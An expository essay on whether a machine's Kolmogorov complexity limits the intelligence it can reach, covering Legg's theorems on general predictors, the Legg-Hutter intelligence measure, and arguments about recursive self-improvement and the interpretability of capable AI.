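# Whether the size of a machine's description measures the intelligence it can reach

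## What description size measures, and what it is compared with

The description size of a machine is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity, or K. Computer scientists and writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether K is any guide to how intelligent the machine can become. Someone might expect it to be, because a mind that copes with a complicated world presumably contains a lot of information, and K is the standard measure of how much information an object contains.

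Two facts count against that expectation. First, a stronger program can have a shorter description than a weaker one. A program that multiplies any two whole numbers takes a few lines. A program that multiplies correctly except for ten thousand scattered pairs, where its wrong answers follow no pattern, takes more because an exact specification has to list the errors. Second, the size of a computer barely affects the length of its description. To turn a design for a computer with a billion identical memory cells into a design for one with 10^100, you only have to change the number, which takes a few characters.

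But a theorem supports the other side. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, the computer scientist Shane Legg proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must have roughly that complexity itself. The theorem and the two facts are all true, and seeing how they fit together requires being precise about what the description describes and what "intelligence" means.

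### Strings, and then predictors

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines K(x) as the length of the shortest program that prints x, a string of symbols, on a reference machine and then halts. This length includes any data the program needs. The reference machine is a fixed universal computer or general-purpose programming language. It has unlimited memory, and the program's running time does not count towards K(x). Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the idea behind this measure in the 1960s.

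The first million decimal digits of pi fill about 3.3 million bits when written out. But a short program can compute them one after another, and specifying where to stop takes only about 20 more bits. In general, describing the first n digits takes a fixed number of bits plus a number on the order of log n. Some values of n require even fewer, since a round number like 10^6 has a shorter description than most numbers of its size.

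A million flips of a fair coin can be written as a string of a million bits, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A program can contain the string verbatim and print it, which takes a million bits plus a little overhead to mark where the string ends. A much shorter program almost never exists, because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits. So fewer than one string in 2^k has a description more than k bits shorter than the string itself. The chance that the coin flips have a description more than 20 bits shorter is less than one in a million.

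K is therefore highest for noise. Shalizi (2015), in a notebook also titled *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives this as his reason for doubting that K is a useful measure of complexity, though he thinks it would be a good measure of randomness if anybody could calculate it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, guesses that the true laws of physics would take about 500 bits to write down. A program that runs those laws and prints the whole universe would then also take about 500 bits. A program that prints only the Earth would take far more, because it has to pick the Earth out from everything else. Yudkowsky warns that somebody who takes "complexity" to mean a huge mechanism full of gears will get this backwards. More bits can't by themselves mean more intelligence, since a disk full of random bits has as many as its capacity allows.

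The machines at issue respond to what they observe, so the thing described is a function rather than a single string. Legg's predictors are programs that take any finite string of 0s and 1s, the symbols seen so far, and always halt and output a single bit, the guess at the next symbol. K of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes the same function from observations to predictions. The function has infinitely many input-output pairs, but one finite program covers them all, and a description of the predictor does not have to include a description of what it will see. The predictor that always answers 0 has a tiny K. Two programs that give the same guess for every input have the same K, even if one has clumsier code or takes far longer to run.

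### How firm the number is

K depends on the reference machine, which looks like a serious flaw, since a language with a built-in command for "print pi" would make pi look simpler than it is. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal languages there is a constant C such that the two values of K differ by at most C, for every string x:

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

Suppose the shortest Java program for x has 5,000 bits. Putting a Java interpreter written in LISP in front of those bits gives a LISP program for x, so K in LISP exceeds K in Java by at most the length of the interpreter. A LISP interpreter written in Java gives a similar bound in the other direction. Neither interpreter depends on x, so the two values of K differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x.

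The theorem holds only for universal machines of the kind that Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, calls "optimal". He describes one that is not optimal, which runs a program q only when it arrives written twice in a row, as qq. This machine can compute everything an ordinary universal machine can, but every description on it is twice as long, so no constant bounds the difference in length.

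Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, add that the constant is small for reasonable reference machines. It still affects exact values of K, and Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that the theory supports meaningful statements about how K grows, but that the exact K of one particular object means little. Similarly, if two machines' descriptions differ by a few dozen bits, another reference machine may well reverse their order, but switching between everyday programming languages won't reverse a difference of a billion bits.

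A worse problem is that no program computes K. Suppose a 10,000-bit program did. With a few more instructions, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is at least a million. The new program would be only slightly longer, because stating the number one million takes at most about 40 bits and the search loop adds a small fixed amount. It would therefore print, from little more than 10,000 bits, a string that by definition needs at least a million. This is a contradiction, so the supposed program does not exist.

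One can approximate K from above by running every program up to the length of x (plus a constant) for t steps and recording the shortest one that has printed x and halted. As t grows, the estimate falls until it reaches K(x). But Vitányi shows that no procedure can decide whether the estimate has reached K(x), because a shorter program that is still running might later halt with x as its output. No computable procedure converges to K from below either.

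In practice, people estimate K by the length of the data after compression with a program such as gzip. Grünwald and Vitányi defend this for most strings found in practice, while Shalizi denies that gzip approximates K. The digits of pi illustrate the disagreement. An ordinary compressor finds no pattern in a million of them except that they are decimal digits, so it compresses them to about 3.3 million bits, though their K is a tiny fraction of that. Vitányi holds that compressors work well if the data contain no hidden mathematical structure of this sort. He treats the absence of such structure in natural data as an assumption, not a theorem.

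K is a bit harder to determine for a predictor than for a string, because no finite amount of testing can show that two programs agree on every input. The length of any working program is an upper bound on K for its behaviour, but showing that a behaviour needs a long description takes a proof, not a measurement.

### Four things that get described

Much of the confusion in this area comes from not specifying what "the machine's description" refers to. Legg and Hutter give the example of a simple learner that keeps a table of the observations it has received and the actions it took, with statistics on the reward that followed each action. When an observation recurs, the learner takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten, and a random action otherwise. At least four things could be taken for the description of this machine.

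- Its source code, which would fit on a page. As a text this includes the names of variables and whatever comments the programmer left.
- Its input-output behaviour, meaning the function from everything that has happened so far to the probabilities of its next action. K of this function is at most the length of the source code, give or take a constant, and it may be less.
- Its physical layout. A blueprint that says "repeat this memory cell a billion times" is short. An exact record of where every atom of the computer sits would be enormous, and nearly all of it would have no bearing on what the machine does.
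- Its contents after learning, which is to say the filled-in table. After a year in a rich environment the table may hold gigabytes that no short program could reproduce, though the source code has not changed by a character.

The extra bits in the table come from outside, from the observations and the random actions. The source code is a starting design, specified before learning began, and the table is a learned state. A genome is related to the synaptic strengths of an adult brain in roughly the same way. People who call the description of a mind short usually mean the starting design, and people who call it long often mean the learned state, so both can be right about the same machine.

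### Two ways to measure ability

"The intelligence a machine can reach" has at least two precise meanings in this literature, and they behave differently.

Legg measures a predictor by which sequences it can learn. A predictor learns an infinite sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. It may make any finite number of mistakes first, and it has unlimited data, time and memory. For example, a predictor that always answers 0 learns every sequence that eventually settles into zeros, even if the opening stretch is far more complex than the predictor. A predictor reaches level n on Legg's scale if it can learn every computable sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity K is at most n.

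Legg and Hutter score something broader. An agent interacts with an environment: the environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and so on. V is the total reward the agent can expect in a given environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. To get one number they add up V over all computable environments. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally, and the authors make the simple ones count for more:

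Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over the environments μ. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit description has a weight of about a billionth. The stated reason for this weighting is Occam's razor: several hypotheses usually fit the evidence, an intelligent agent prefers the simplest, and the weights reward it for doing so. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays chess superbly but does badly in nearly every other environment, so by this measure it scores below the simple table-keeping learner described above.

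The K in this formula is the complexity of the environment. The agent's own description size appears nowhere in it. Two agents with the same behaviour get the same score whether the code of one runs to a page or to a million pages, and nothing in the definition favours simple agents or complex ones. That matters because the formula can easily leave the impression that it ties intelligence to simplicity in the agent. Whether a high score *requires* a long program is a further question, which the definition leaves open. (The score also inherits the faults of K: nobody can compute it exactly, and it shifts with the reference machine.)

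### One program, or the shortest at its level

Legg and Hutter's remark that a problem is hard when its simplest good solution is complex suggests how to put that further question. The remark concerns the simplest of all possible good solutions, not the length of any particular one. Legg uses the same kind of measure for sequences, the size of the smallest predictor that can learn a given sequence.

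In December 2010 Anna Salamon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, proposed a general version. She defined k(x, y) as the length of the shortest program that attains an intelligence of at least x using at most y computation. She took x to be the Legg-Hutter score, but any stated measure of ability would do. She was interested in forecasting. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) ask in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as in physics, or have to be a collection of special-purpose tricks. This is roughly the question of whether k(x, y) stays small when x is high and y is a feasible amount of computation.

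The smallest size for a level is a different quantity from the size of any given program, and much of the dispute comes from confusing the two. Suppose program A reaches level 5 with 10,000 bits, and program B, on the same computing budget, reaches level 8 with 3,000. B can be both stronger and shorter because A, like most programs, is not the shortest at its level. B also reaches level 5, so the smallest size for that level is at most 3,000 bits. The smallest size can never fall as the level rises, because any program that reaches the higher level also reaches the lower one, and it can never rise as the budget grows.

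By definition, a program of b bits cannot reach a level whose smallest size, for its budget, is more than b. Any cap on intelligence would have to take this form. The limit concerns the program's actual length, not K. K ignores running time, so the shortest program with the same behaviour might be too slow for the budget, and K can safely stand in for length only where computing is unlimited. Whether the cap matters depends on how fast k grows, which differs greatly between measures. On Legg's scale, k rises by about one bit for each bit of n, even with unlimited computing. On the Legg-Hutter score, Salamon expected k to stay quite small, given enough computing, at any level a program can reach at all. One likely reason is that a machine that fails in some very complex environment loses almost nothing on the Legg-Hutter score, whereas on Legg's scale a single sequence it cannot learn keeps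 it from reaching the level.

There are three main views on how description size relates to intelligence. The first, which rests mainly on Legg's theorem, is that description size limits the intelligence a machine can reach. The second, which Yudkowsky defends, accepts the theorems but denies that more bits bring more ability just because great ability needs many bits. On this view, description size is nearly useless as a guide to what a machine can do. The third treats a short description as a sign of intelligence, on the grounds that understanding something means needing fewer words to describe it.

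## Why a general predictor needs a long description

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction describes a predictor that learns every computable sequence and can be defined in only a few lines. The predictor considers every program that could have produced the symbols seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions according to those weights. It also learns quickly. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, explain that its total expected error over an endless sequence is no larger than the number of bits needed to state the right hypothesis. But a computer can only approximate the calculation, without ever finding out how good the approximation has become.

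Legg proved that an ordinary program can't be nearly as general and still be short. His proof is the strongest argument that description size limits intelligence.

The proof concerns computable sequences, which are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program writes out symbol by symbol. K of such a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it. A predictor reaches level n if it eventually stops making mistakes on every computable sequence whose K is at most n, and P_n is the set of predictors that reach level n. Nobody has to be able to tell when the last mistake has happened. A member of P_1000 learns to predict any sequence that a program of up to 1,000 bits (125 bytes, or about two lines of text) can generate.

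### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

A predictor that first guesses 0, and then always expects the last symbol to repeat, fails on a sequence built from the opposite of each of its guesses. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0. It then guesses 0, so the next symbol is 1. The predictor gets every symbol of the resulting sequence wrong, even though 101010… is a pattern a child could continue.

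A simple predictor can learn 101010… by guessing 0 for the first two symbols and then repeating the symbol from two places back. It is right from the third symbol on. But the same procedure, choosing the opposite of each guess, also defeats this predictor by producing 11001100…. A third predictor could learn that sequence, but the procedure would produce another sequence that defeats it.

The procedure works on any predictor p. A program runs p on the empty string and writes the opposite of its guess, then runs p on that one symbol and writes the opposite again, and so on forever. It never gets stuck, because a predictor by definition always halts with a guess. The program consists of p and a short loop that flips the guesses, and the loop is the same whatever p is. If the program contains the shortest version of p, then

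K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

where ω is the sequence and c is the length of the loop in bits. So every predictor fails completely on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself.

Random guessing doesn't avoid this. If p chooses its guesses with certain probabilities, the program can simulate p long enough to estimate which symbol p is less likely to guess, and write that symbol. On the resulting sequence, p does no better than chance.

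This kind of diagonal argument is older than Legg's paper. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, notes that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used one against Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal rule of confirmation. Legg cites A. P. Dawid, who pointed out in 1985 that for any statistical forecasting system there are sequences on which its stated probabilities go wrong. Neither argument involves the complexity of the bad sequence. Measuring that complexity extends the result that no predictor is perfect to give a lower bound on how long a good predictor has to be.

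### The lower bound, and a predictor that nearly meets it

Suppose p belongs to P_n, and let ω be the sequence that defeats it. Since p does not learn ω, but does learn every computable sequence with K up to n, K(ω) must be greater than n. It is also at most K(p) + c. Putting these together gives

n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, and therefore K(p) > n − c

If the loop takes 100 bits on the chosen reference machine, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 has a K of more than 9,900. Unlimited time, memory and data do not lower this bound, because the proof places no limit on any of them. A large K does not guarantee a capable predictor, and one with a K of a million bits may still fail to learn some very simple sequences.

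Legg also describes a member of P_n whose K is only slightly above n, so the bound is close to the best possible. The obvious strategy for such a predictor is to run all programs of up to n bits in parallel, discard those whose output disagrees with the symbols seen so far, and copy the next symbol from the first remaining program in some fixed order. But some programs print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing another, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. If the predictor waits for a program that never prints again, it never makes its prediction, but if it stops waiting too soon, it may discard the program that generates the sequence.

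His solution is to store a single number, h, which is how many of the programs of up to n bits print forever. To predict the symbol after the first k, the predictor waits until h programs have each printed k + 1 symbols. At first, these h programs may include some that later stop printing. But there are only finitely many programs, so once k is large enough, none of the programs that eventually stop can print k + 1 symbols, and the h programs are exactly the ones that print forever. Any of them that generates a sequence different from the observed one eventually disagrees with it and is discarded. After the last of these is discarded, the predictor makes no more mistakes.

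There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits. The number h therefore fits into about n + 1 bits, plus 2 log₂(n+1) bits to mark where it ends. The rest of the predictor has some fixed length d, which gives

K(p) < n + 1 + 2 log₂(n+1) + d

For n = 1,000, this is about 1,021 bits plus the constant, so the smallest size for level n is very nearly n bits.

Nearly all of those bits are h. No short program can compute h from n, because the predictor could then use that program instead of storing h, and its K would be on the order of log n, which the lower bound rules out. A strong predictor on this scale therefore needs to know which computations continue and which stop producing output. A comment under Wyeth's essay describes a related idea. The predictor stores some digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. It runs more and more programs for longer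 and longer until the share that have halted agrees with the stored digits, and it uses the time this takes to decide how long to wait in future. The commenter thinks that each extra digit halves, on average, the weight of the programs that the predictor still handles badly.

A single sequence can require as long a predictor as level n does, so the length isn't due only to the number of sequences the level covers. For every n, Legg constructs a sequence with a K of about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. He combines all the predictors shorter than n bits into one program, which at each step copies the guess of whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. He then builds a sequence in which every term differs from the combined program's guess. At every step, a predictor with the fewest mistakes therefore makes another one, and because there are only finitely many predictors,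 the mistakes of every one of them grow without limit. The combined program takes about n bits because it has to store how many of the shorter programs are valid predictors, which is again information about which programs halt.

### Why nobody can certify a strong predictor

Legg derived a second theorem from the first. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference, such as those of set theory, in which a computer can check every proof. For any such system there is a number m such that, if n is greater than m, the system contains no proof that any particular program belongs to P_n.

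The argument resembles the one that shows K to be uncomputable. Fix n, and suppose that the system can prove of some program that it belongs to P_n. A search program can then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that ends in a statement of the form "p belongs to P_n", and print that p. The search program has to contain the axioms, a proof checker and the number n. The axioms and the checker have a fixed length, while n takes on the order of log n bits. But the search program is itself a description of the p that it prints, so

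K(p) < O(log n)

up to a constant. If p really belongs to P_n, the lower bound gives K(p) > n − c. For large n these two inequalities contradict each other, because n grows much faster than log n. The search therefore never finds a proof, although P_n has members for every n. (The theorem as Legg states it requires only that the system be consistent, but the argument also relies on the statements it proves about P_n being true.)

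He estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, but does not give the calculation. The contradiction appears roughly when n exceeds the length of the search program, so his estimate implies that the axioms and a proof checker fit into about a thousand bits. Even if he is off by a factor of ten or more, ordinary software is far longer than the threshold.

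Legg concludes that mathematics cannot discover very powerful prediction algorithms, and that beyond some point their development has to become mainly experimental. The theorem is a little weaker than this, because a programmer could still find a member of P_n by luck or by trial and error, without being able to prove that it was one. Experiments couldn't prove it either, since no finite run of correct guesses shows that a predictor has made its last mistake. Other properties of the same program may be easy to prove.

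Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* recounts a 2006 debate on Legg's blog about what one can prove about a powerful machine. Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed. Hibbard was not satisfied, arguing that an AI also has to implement its intentions in the physical world. The theorem about P_n does not settle the dispute, because membership in P_n means eventual success on every sequence up to a given complexity, whereas a proof of safety could concern a much narrower property of a design chosen because it was easy to reason about.

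### Which sequences demand a long predictor

A high K doesn't make a sequence hard to learn, as the predictor that always answers 0 shows. Its success might seem trivial, because only zeros remain after the complex opening. Legg (2008) gives an example without this weakness in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. Suppose a coin is flipped a million times and the resulting block is repeated forever. The sequence has a K of about a million bits, and K stays nearly that high however many symbols are cut off the front. Yet a program of a few lines can learn it. The program tries every combination of an opening stretch and a repeating block, shortest first, until it finds one that fits the symbols seen so far, then continues the pattern. It is wrong about half the time during the first million symbols, and it stops making mistakes soon after the block starts to repeat.

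The million bits are in the observations, so the program doesn't have to contain them. Legg adds that more elaborate programs of the same kind can learn any primitive recursive sequence, which is roughly any sequence a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. So if a sequence requires a long predictor, the predictor must need information that it could never get from observing the sequence.

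Legg found that such sequences must be extraordinarily slow to compute. He describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, writes the nth symbol after fewer than 2^n steps in total. Given n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It keeps those that reproduce the n symbols and print at least one more, then predicts the next symbol printed by the first of these in a fixed order. It works out n from the length of its input, so its code doesn't have to contain anything about the particular sequence. As the data accumulate, it runs longer programs for more steps, and eventually it includes the right one and settles on it. It doesn't need the number h, because the time limit determines when it stops waiting.

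This predictor has the same fixed length whether the sequence has a K of a hundred bits or a trillion. No sequence that a program can generate within the 2^n limit needs a longer predictor. The limit can be any other computable function, even one as large as 2^(2^n), though the predictor is then slightly longer. Legg writes that the sequences behind his main theorem are "practically impossible to compute".

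Hibbard compares the limit with an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 elementary operations in its history. 2^n passes that figure at around n = 400, so a physical process that has produced more than a few hundred symbols must have stayed within the limit so far. Hibbard argues that, for the physical world, it is reasonable to accept this short program as the elegant universal predictor that the title of Legg's paper refers to. If he is right, the lower bound on length does not constrain predictors of any data that anybody will ever see, provided that they can use unlimited computation.

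But the short predictor is far too slow to run. Running all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each takes about 4^(n+1) steps, so the predictor would reach Lloyd's limit on computation at around its 200th guess. Hibbard leaves open whether a predictor that someone could actually run can learn every sequence the universe can generate.

Legg's remarks on computing time suggest that his proof also holds for measures of complexity that count time or memory. The program that defeats a predictor runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction, which takes barely more computation than running the predictor alone. A short predictor must therefore be slower than the programs that generate some of the simple sequences it is meant to learn. In this sense, more computation can substitute for a longer description.

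### Opponents who can see the predictions

To produce the sequence that defeats a predictor, a source of data would have to base each symbol on what the predictor is going to guess. Real sources sometimes do roughly this. Hibbard mentions financial markets, warfare and politics, where people observe each other's predictions and gain by making them fail. He models this as a game between a predictor, which tries to match the next symbol, and an evader, which sees the predictor's past guesses and tries to produce a symbol that doesn't match.

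He proves a counterpart of the result about fast sequences. For any computable limit on running time, there is a predictor that eventually beats every evader working within the limit, and an evader that eventually beats every predictor working within it. Each wins by simulating all its possible opponents, which takes far more computing than they have. The size of its description matters little. The weaker side can avoid losing only by choosing truly at random, which wins half the rounds against any opponent. Pseudo-random numbers don't work, because a sufficiently powerful opponent can work out the program that generates them.

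Hibbard also ran the game with simple programs that learn an opponent's habits from lookup tables. Both programs started with tables of the same size, and a program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one program ended up with all the memory and kept it, unless Hibbard made random moves frequent enough. This is modest evidence that computing resources also decide the game at realistic scales. Hibbard built the feedback into the rules by rewarding the winner with a bigger table, so the experiments add only the finding that a bigger table helps.

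### What Legg concluded for artificial intelligence

Legg reads his results as bad news for anyone hoping to derive a practical general intelligence from an elegant theory. A theory precise enough to build a predictor from amounts to a description of that predictor, so by the lower bound a theory of very general prediction has to be long. He argues that very powerful agents must be complex too, because an agent that tries to maximise its future rewards has to predict them. In the thesis he writes that the theorem ends the hope of an algorithm that is both extremely general and relatively simple. Legg and colleagues go as far as saying there is "no hope for a general learning algorithm" that is computable, implementable and able to learn any computable data.

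This last claim is literally true, and the flipping argument alone proves it. But the obstacle concerns sequences that nobody could generate, and because Legg and colleagues leave out the result about fast sequences, a reader could easily think it concerns the data that scientists and companies collect. In his more careful 2006 paper, Legg traces the whole problem to sequences that take an extreme amount of computation to generate, and considers how to change the question to avoid them. Limiting the time or memory of whatever generates the sequence makes the problem trivial, since the short, slow predictor then learns every sequence. Limiting only the predictors leaves the old obstacles in place and adds new ones. He thinks the reasonable course is probably to limit both, and to ask how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it eventually does. He admits that this problem is much harder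 and does not attempt it.

### From a long description to an inscrutable machine

Participants in online discussions of AI safety have also argued from the theorem that a computable learner can only predict complex data by being equally complex, so AI systems must become harder to interpret as they become more capable. Interpreting a system here means working out from its internal parts how it arrives at its outputs. Some also think the theorem explains why early attempts to base safe AI on clean mathematics achieved so little.

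The first step is wrong as it stands. A few lines of code can learn a sequence that repeats the same million coin flips forever, though the code is far simpler than the sequence. Legg's bound applies to a predictor that learns *every* sequence up to some complexity, and it depends on sequences that are practically impossible to compute. Text, images and laboratory measurements don't contain such sequences.

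Wyeth makes a more careful version of the argument, which he labels intuitive speculation. He thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence could exist, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. His reasons include the theorem and the record of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The algorithm that trains a transformer is fairly simple, but the trained model is enormously complicated. People use the trained model, not the training algorithm, and they compare the model's ability to learn from its prompt with Solomonoff's predictor. He concludes that a short starting algorithm may not help much with safety.

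The theorem does little to explain the observation about transformers, though the observation is sound. If a model bases each guess on a fixed number of the most recent symbols and always picks the likeliest continuation, the sequence that defeats it must eventually repeat, because there are only finitely many stretches of that length and the same stretch always leads to the same next symbol. The short program for repeating sequences therefore learns this sequence, but the model never does, even if it has billions of stored numbers. Such a model is far from general enough for the theorem to require that it be long. More likely, it is large because it has absorbed a great many facts, such as what colour tyres usually are, that no short rule would generate.

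A long description can still be intelligible. Wikipedia has a very high K and nobody could hold all of it in mind, but people find their way around it easily because it is divided into articles with titles and links. Legg's proof does not rule out a powerful predictor organised in a similar way. A program can also have a short description without anybody being able to understand what it will do. The Collatz rule fits on one line: halve an even number, and triple an odd one and add 1. Mathematicians tried for more than eighty years to prove that repeating it always leads to 1, without success.

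## Why a program cannot write a more complex program unaided

Legg's lower bound concerns how long a very general predictor must be. A second argument for a limit concerns where the extra length could come from. A program that runs without input can rearrange its contents indefinitely, but it can hardly lengthen its own shortest description. If more intelligence required a longer description, a machine cut off from the world could never become much more intelligent than it was when it started. Writers on AI have used this argument against recursive self-improvement, the idea that a program could write a better program, which would write a better one still, and so on.

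### How little a closed system can gain

A closed system is a deterministic program that receives no input and no random numbers after it starts. Suppose p is the text of such a program. To reproduce everything in its memory after t steps, you need p, the number t, and a short routine that runs p for t steps and prints the result. The routine is the same for every p and every t, so if its length is c,

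K(contents after t steps) ≤ K(p) + K(t) + c

The descriptions of p and t have to mark where they end so that the routine can tell them apart. K(t) is at most about log₂ t bits, plus a few more to mark its end. Lloyd estimated that the universe has performed 10^120 operations in its history. A closed system that ran for that many steps would gain at most about 420 bits (roughly fifty characters of text) plus the constant.

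If the program itself determines when to stop and print its output, the description doesn't need t, and K of the output is at most K(p) + c. If the output is another program, q, the bound also covers q's behaviour, because a short routine can run p to get q and then run q.

People sometimes state this limit without its constant. In June 2008 Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, asked the SL4 mailing list whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI). His post, *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), lists among the arguments against RSI that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (K). Peter de Blanc answered with a counterexample. A machine builds a copy of itself with the model number raised by one, and the copy does the same. The series contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely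 many machines have a K as low as the first one's, so at some point a machine in the series builds a successor with a higher K than its own. *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) accepts the example and gives the correct theorem, that the K of a function's output is at most the K of the function plus the K of its input plus a small constant.

The constant might seem to leave a loophole, since a million generations could each add c bits. But a single loop covers all of them. To describe the nth program in the series, you need the first program, the number n, and an instruction to keep replacing the current program with its successor until the nth appears:

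K(P_n) ≤ K(P_1) + K(n) + c

K(n) grows no faster than the logarithm of n, apart from the few bits that mark where the description of n ends. A million generations therefore add about 30 bits in total, plus a single constant.

### Mahoney's self-improving series

Mahoney published this result in a draft paper announced on the same list in September 2008. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the definitions behind it. A goal is a function that gives every possible output a score. A program has that goal if its score never falls as it gets more time, and always rises again eventually. One program improves on another if both have the same goal and it eventually scores higher in the same time. A program is recursively self-improving if, on a special input, it prints a program that improves on it, which in turn prints an improvement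 on itself, and so on without end. Mahoney proved that the nth program in such a series has a K of at most O(log n), where the size of the first program counts as part of the constant.

Yampolskiy takes the theorem to imply that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice. This follows if knowledge is measured in bits of K, but a program's score on its goal can rise without limit while K barely grows. Suppose the goal is to print as large a number as possible, and the nth program multiplies its allotted time by n and prints the answer. It writes its successor by changing n to n + 1. The series can continue forever, with each program printing a larger number than the one before, and K grows only as fast as the description of n.

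Mahoney called his own example program "rather trivial", and the discussion that followed showed why trivial examples are hard to exclude. Denis (2008), in *Re: A model of RSI*, had argued that a program gains nothing special by rewriting itself, because no firm line separates code from data. For example, a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle keeps a list of unfinished moves in memory. One could call that list a program that constantly rewrites itself, though nobody would call the puzzle-solver self-improving. Mahoney agreed that, under his definitions, a self-rewriting program was no different from an ordinary program that would do better with more time.

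He then suggested reserving the term for improvement that uses no information from outside. Books on how to write books would qualify, as would using computers to design faster computers, but machine learning, education and evolution would not. The theorem then applies to self-improvement, but the definition excludes most of the processes that have made anything more intelligent so far. Even the examples he says qualify are doubtful, because engineers who design a faster computer test the chips, and the results are information that nobody had at the start.

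### The premise in atroyn's argument

A Twitter user called atroyn turned the bound into a general argument against recursive self-improvement. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, an essay written in reply, quotes most of it. In steps, it goes:

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity, K.
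3. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world, so it must express more of the world's complexity, and must therefore have a larger K.
4. To improve itself recursively, a program would have to write a more intelligent program, which by step 3 would have a larger K.
5. No program can write a program with a larger K than its own.
6. Recursive self-improvement is therefore impossible.

Step 5 is the non-growth bound with its constant left out. Step 3 also needs the premise that more intelligence requires a larger K, which the non-growth bound does not support. That premise is false in general, because a program with many irregular errors can have a larger K than a correct one.

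atroyn defends step 3 by saying that K of the first program was supposed to be the minimal expression of intelligence at its level, so an equally good program with a smaller K would be a contradiction. This confuses K of the first program with the smallest size for its level, which may be far less.

Some commenters on the essay tried to save the argument by assuming that the first program is the shortest at its level. Others replied that very few programs are, and that the first self-improving AI, written by people, is unlikely to be one of them. Even with the assumption, there is no contradiction. Any better program would be at least as long as the first, but the non-growth bound still allows the first program to write one up to c bits longer. How much better that program could be depends on how quickly the smallest size rises with ability. An extra c bits allow a gain of about c levels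 on Legg's scale, and might allow a very large gain on a scale where the smallest size hardly rises.

Another commenter asked whether the argument would also prove that evolution is impossible, or that a child can't learn. As atroyn states it, it would, because none of the six steps includes the condition that the program receives no outside information. The bound itself doesn't rule out evolution or learning, since children and evolving populations take in information all the time.

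A question on another forum raised the same worry about a single string, S, the source code of an intelligence better than any program below a certain K. A closed program below that K can print S in a list of all possible strings, but it can't single S out. That leaves three possibilities: no such S exists, because some finite method of thinking is so good that, given enough hardware, no other method beats it in principle; the program gets the missing bits from outside; or it stops improving before it reaches S. One participant thought the first possibility was true for practical purposes, since a machine could draw on the entire intellectual output of the human race before it reached any limit. Another called it plainly false, because for any machine there are problems it can't solve but some other machine can. Both can be right if the problems that the best practical method can't solve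 are as remote from ordinary life as the sequences in Legg's proof.

A closed program cannot get around the bound by testing the strings on the list one by one. If a short program could recognise S by a test it carried out internally, that test would amount to a short description of S, and S would not have a high K. The results that pick out S therefore have to come from the world outside the program.

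### Von Neumann's critical size

The intuition that a machine can only make something simpler than itself is older than Kolmogorov complexity. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann compared factory machinery, which makes things less complicated than itself, with living organisms, which reproduce and over many generations evolve into more complicated forms. He concluded that an automaton with fewer than some critical number of parts can only build automata less complex than itself, while a larger one can build its equals or superiors, in a process that can "become explosive".

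Von Neumann never defined this complexity precisely, but he described it as "the potentiality to do things", meaning how difficult a machine's operations are rather than how complicated the machine itself is. K, by contrast, stays the same when a machine copies itself exactly, and it has no threshold above which it can explode in a closed system, because the non-growth bound applies to programs of every size. An explosion of the kind von Neumann had in mind must therefore either be a growth in ability without a growth in K, or require something outside the system, such as random mutation, to add to the description.

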